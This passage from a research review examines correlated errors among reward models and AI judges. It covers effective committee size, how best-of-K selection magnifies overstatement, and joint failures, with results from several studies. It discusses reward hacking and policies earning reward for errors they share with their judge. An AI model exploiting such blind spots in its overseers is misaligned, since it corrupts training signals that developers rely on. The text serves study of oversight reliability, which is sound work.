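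Even these gains may be overstated. A gold model can share the reward models' bias toward long answers or lists, in which case some reward hacking is scored as improvement. Experiments on problems with known correct answers avoid this flaw. In the one that tested whether a committee of judges could prevent a known collapse, the committee failed. But that experiment used math problems with a single right answer, which are an unusual task, and it included only one way of combining the judges.

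Small policies make the results harder to interpret. When Wang rewarded a policy with 0.5 billion parameters for correct answers, using the same training settings, its accuracy on new problems didn't measurably improve either. If such a policy fails to improve when a judge rewards it, the judge may not be the cause. None of these studies trained a policy with more than 14 billion parameters, and more capable policies may find errors that these small ones missed.

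These experiments also measure average performance, not the largest regret over a set of plausible reward hypotheses. Their results support using an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models for a gain of a few percentage points. They don't show that the ensemble limits the loss when all its members are wrong.

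## Measurements of shared error among reward models and AI judges

A committee of reward models or AI judges averages out only the errors that its members don't share. The effective size of a five-judge committee therefore ranges from one, if the judges always err together, to five, if they err independently. Researchers have measured where real committees fall in this range.

### How many opinions a committee holds

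Suppose J judges score the same response, and judge j's score misses the true value by eⱼ. Every error has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

For independent judges, the variance would be σ²/J. The committee is therefore as accurate as

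J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 and ten count as 1.8, and no number of judges counts as more than 2. In general, the ceiling is 1/ρ.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for accuracy when errors are normally distributed. If each judge is right 84% of the time and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, four judges together are right 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%. Ten equally accurate judges with independent errors would reach 99.9%.

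### Why disagreement is a poor warning

Developers who can't observe a committee's errors might watch for disagreement among its members instead. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on reward models fine-tuned from a single language model. They treated the judgments of a reward model trained on far more data as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and the committee's actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranks the errors perfectly. A reward model trained on 4,096 summary comparisons chosen using disagreement was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

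Afrin and Shihab explain this result in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part uⱼ of its own. The average score then has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, has an expected value of Var(u)·(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c at all. Here are two committees of five:

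| Committee | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Varied judges | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The varied judges disagree ten times as much, yet their average has less than a third of the error variance.

The scores alone cannot reveal a common-mode error, meaning one that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges score a long answer 3 and a short answer 1. The long answer may be better by two points, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may overrate length. Both cases produce the same scores. More generally, if each score is the true quality plus the judge's error, we can add any function of the answer to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error without changing the scores. Detecting a common-mode error therefore requires evidence from outside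 the committee or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Choosing the best of K candidates by committee score favours responses that the committee overrates. Afrin and Shihab limit the damage by assuming that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the committee's error z on each response satisfies E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. For any positive λ, the expected value of the largest of the K errors is then at most

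(1/λ) · log(Σ E[exp(λzₖ)]) ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

Setting λ = √(2·log K/v) makes the right side as small as possible and gives

√(2v·log K).

On average, the committee overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most this amount, apart from any offset shared by every response to the prompt. The expected regret relative to the truly best candidate is at most twice this amount. This is because a worse response is chosen over a better one only if its error exceeds the better one's by at least their difference in quality, and two errors can't differ by more than the largest and smallest do.

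With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 for a single judge. An unlimited number of judges with ρ = 0.5 would reduce it to 1.86, but raising the number of candidates to 1,024 would bring it back to 2.63.

Typical results can be far below these limits. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limits also hold when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the committee's errors still average zero given everything that came before. Training a policy against the committee can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the committee overrates.

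### A theorem that averaging works

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that when a policy is trained with a KL penalty on the average of n reward models, the gap between its true reward and that of a policy trained on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The gap is at most a constant times the averaged reward's typical error on the original policy's responses. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because independent errors partly cancel.

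The theorem assumes that the rewards are bounded, the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, and the mean of that distribution is exactly the true reward. Shared error violates the last assumption. Reward models retrained with different random seeds can count as independent draws, but if they all overrate long answers, averaging more of them only brings the policy closer to the best one for a reward that overrates long answers.

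For example, suppose each model's own error has a standard deviation of 1 and the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error is 1.12 for one model, 0.67 for the average of five and 0.51 for the average of 100, and it never falls below 0.5. Here ρ = 0.2, so the committee's average can never be more accurate than the average of five equally noisy models with independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

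### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models, three from the DeBERTa family and one each built on Gemma and Mistral, in all 31 possible panels. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and each panel picked the answer it scored highest. The final test used 120 of the problems, 44 of which had at least one correct answer among the 32.

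| Rule for the panel of five | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to model influences that judges share | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights that minimize the estimated error variance | 13 |

Choosing at random would have found about four. The rules differ by so few problems that none is reliably better than the mean. Compared with the average single judge, the mean of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the chosen answer's score by 0.107 less (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The committee's scores were therefore less inflated, but its choices improved only a little, and it still missed the correct answer on most problems where one was available.

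An earlier run, which used another reward model's scores as the ground truth, found that a panel of four judges from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. This figure may be too low. If the reference model overrates a response, every judge appears to underrate it by the same amount, so the reference model's noise looks like error the judges share. In a simulation where the committee's true error variance was 0.625, a noisy reference model raised the estimate of that variance to 1.63.

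Using two stand-ins can correct this. The researcher measures the committee's errors against each stand-in and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The stand-ins' own errors cancel if they are independent. In the simulation, this method returned the estimate to 0.62. Real stand-ins may not be good enough, however. Two reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

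Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate, a guaranteed limit on overstatement and regret calculated from checked answers. It starts from an upper limit on the committee's error variance,

v̂ + C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where v̂ is the estimate from m pairs of answers, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and C₁ and C₂ are the largest differences that the score ranges allow. With 80 pairs, δ = 2.5% and C₁ = C₂ = 2, the second term is 0.61, while the median estimate v̂ was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and K, the certificate therefore guaranteed nothing beyond what the score ranges already implied. Shrinking the second term to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

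### Nine AI judges, about two votes

Much larger language models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

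The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The table includes two similar tests and RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. The last column shows the accuracy Kohli predicted for independent judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items.

| Test | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
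|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote was no more accurate than the best judge, but developers need correct labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, the judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so developers who didn't know which judge was best would have gained an average of 4.5 percentage points by using the vote instead of picking a judge at random.

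When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges, except for one unstable method that improved results on one test and worsened them on another. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

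Even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Groups of ten human labels, drawn from the same pool, counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels. The judges' shared errors are therefore unlikely to come only from ambiguous items, where some "errors" are reasonable readings.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.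 The cause makes little difference to a committee of models, because a tempting wrong answer can still win the vote.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

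Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirm this with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

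κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. If they instead agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

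A committee of better models makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain overlap more. Shared mistakes also affect a single AI judge, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts would earn reward for mistakes it shares with the judge.

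### When every model is wrong

Effective size describes the error of an average, but a unanimity rule fails when every member approves the same bad response. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often this happens.

Suppose three judges all err on one quarter of the questions, and a different judge errs alone on each of the other three quarters. In a second case, no judge errs on one quarter of the questions, and a different pair errs on each of the other three quarters. In both cases, each judge is wrong half the time and the errors of any two are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective judges. But all three are wrong together on 25% of the questions in the first case and never in the second.

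Chen then counted joint failures among as many as 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The maths and science tests used different numbers of models, but the two science formats are directly comparable because the free-response questions were a subset of the multiple-choice ones with the options removed. When dozens of models answer a question with four options, at least one will usually guess correctly, so the multiple-choice studies probably understate how often every model in a committee fails on open-ended work, which is most of what a chatbot does.

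On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. The counts are small, so the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Wrong answer keys or grading mistakes could also look like joint failures. Chen had to regrade all the answers after finding that an earlier automatic grader had misread wordy responses.

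If every model gets a question wrong, voting or any other method that picks one of their answers will also get it wrong. A committee can avoid the error only if it can reject all the answers, for example by falling back on a safe default or asking a person.

### Choosing members that differ

Changing the random seed adds very little diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when two judges were trained from one base model with different seeds, including the second increased the committee's effective size by only 0.11. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining helps more for reward models.

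Choosing models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared error either. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the panel's effective size to 1.93. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a second-stage checker from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for the pairing whose errors overlapped least and by 3 for the pairing whose errors overlapped most. The useful difference was between a model that was reluctant to commit to a verdict and one that was decisive. These results are only suggestive because the study covered six set-ups and two judges.

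Members also need to be about equally good. When Chen combined every trio from 15 models on a hard test, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples.

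Halving the correlation in Kohli's panel, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the panel's effective size from 2.2 to 3.5. Members that use different evidence, such as a program that runs submitted code or a person who checks a source, seem more likely to achieve this than another language model trained on similar text.

### Testing the committee against outside evidence

A modest number of trusted labels is enough to estimate effective size; Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. The labels can also show which members tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that, on RewardBench, removing one group of correlated judges corrected 150 of the 319 items that the majority had got wrong. That figure doesn't count correct verdicts that the removal might have made wrong, so developers would need to check the effect on all items before dropping the group.

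It takes many labels to show that joint failures are rare. If the members of a committee never all fail on the same item in a random sample of n items, their joint failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 labelled items with no joint failures.

Most of these studies measured judges on fixed test questions. A committee equivalent to two independent judges on those questions may be equivalent to fewer on the responses that training produces. Developers can check this by labelling responses from the trained policy, or from Dandapanthula and colleagues' envelope, and measuring the correlation between the judges' errors again.
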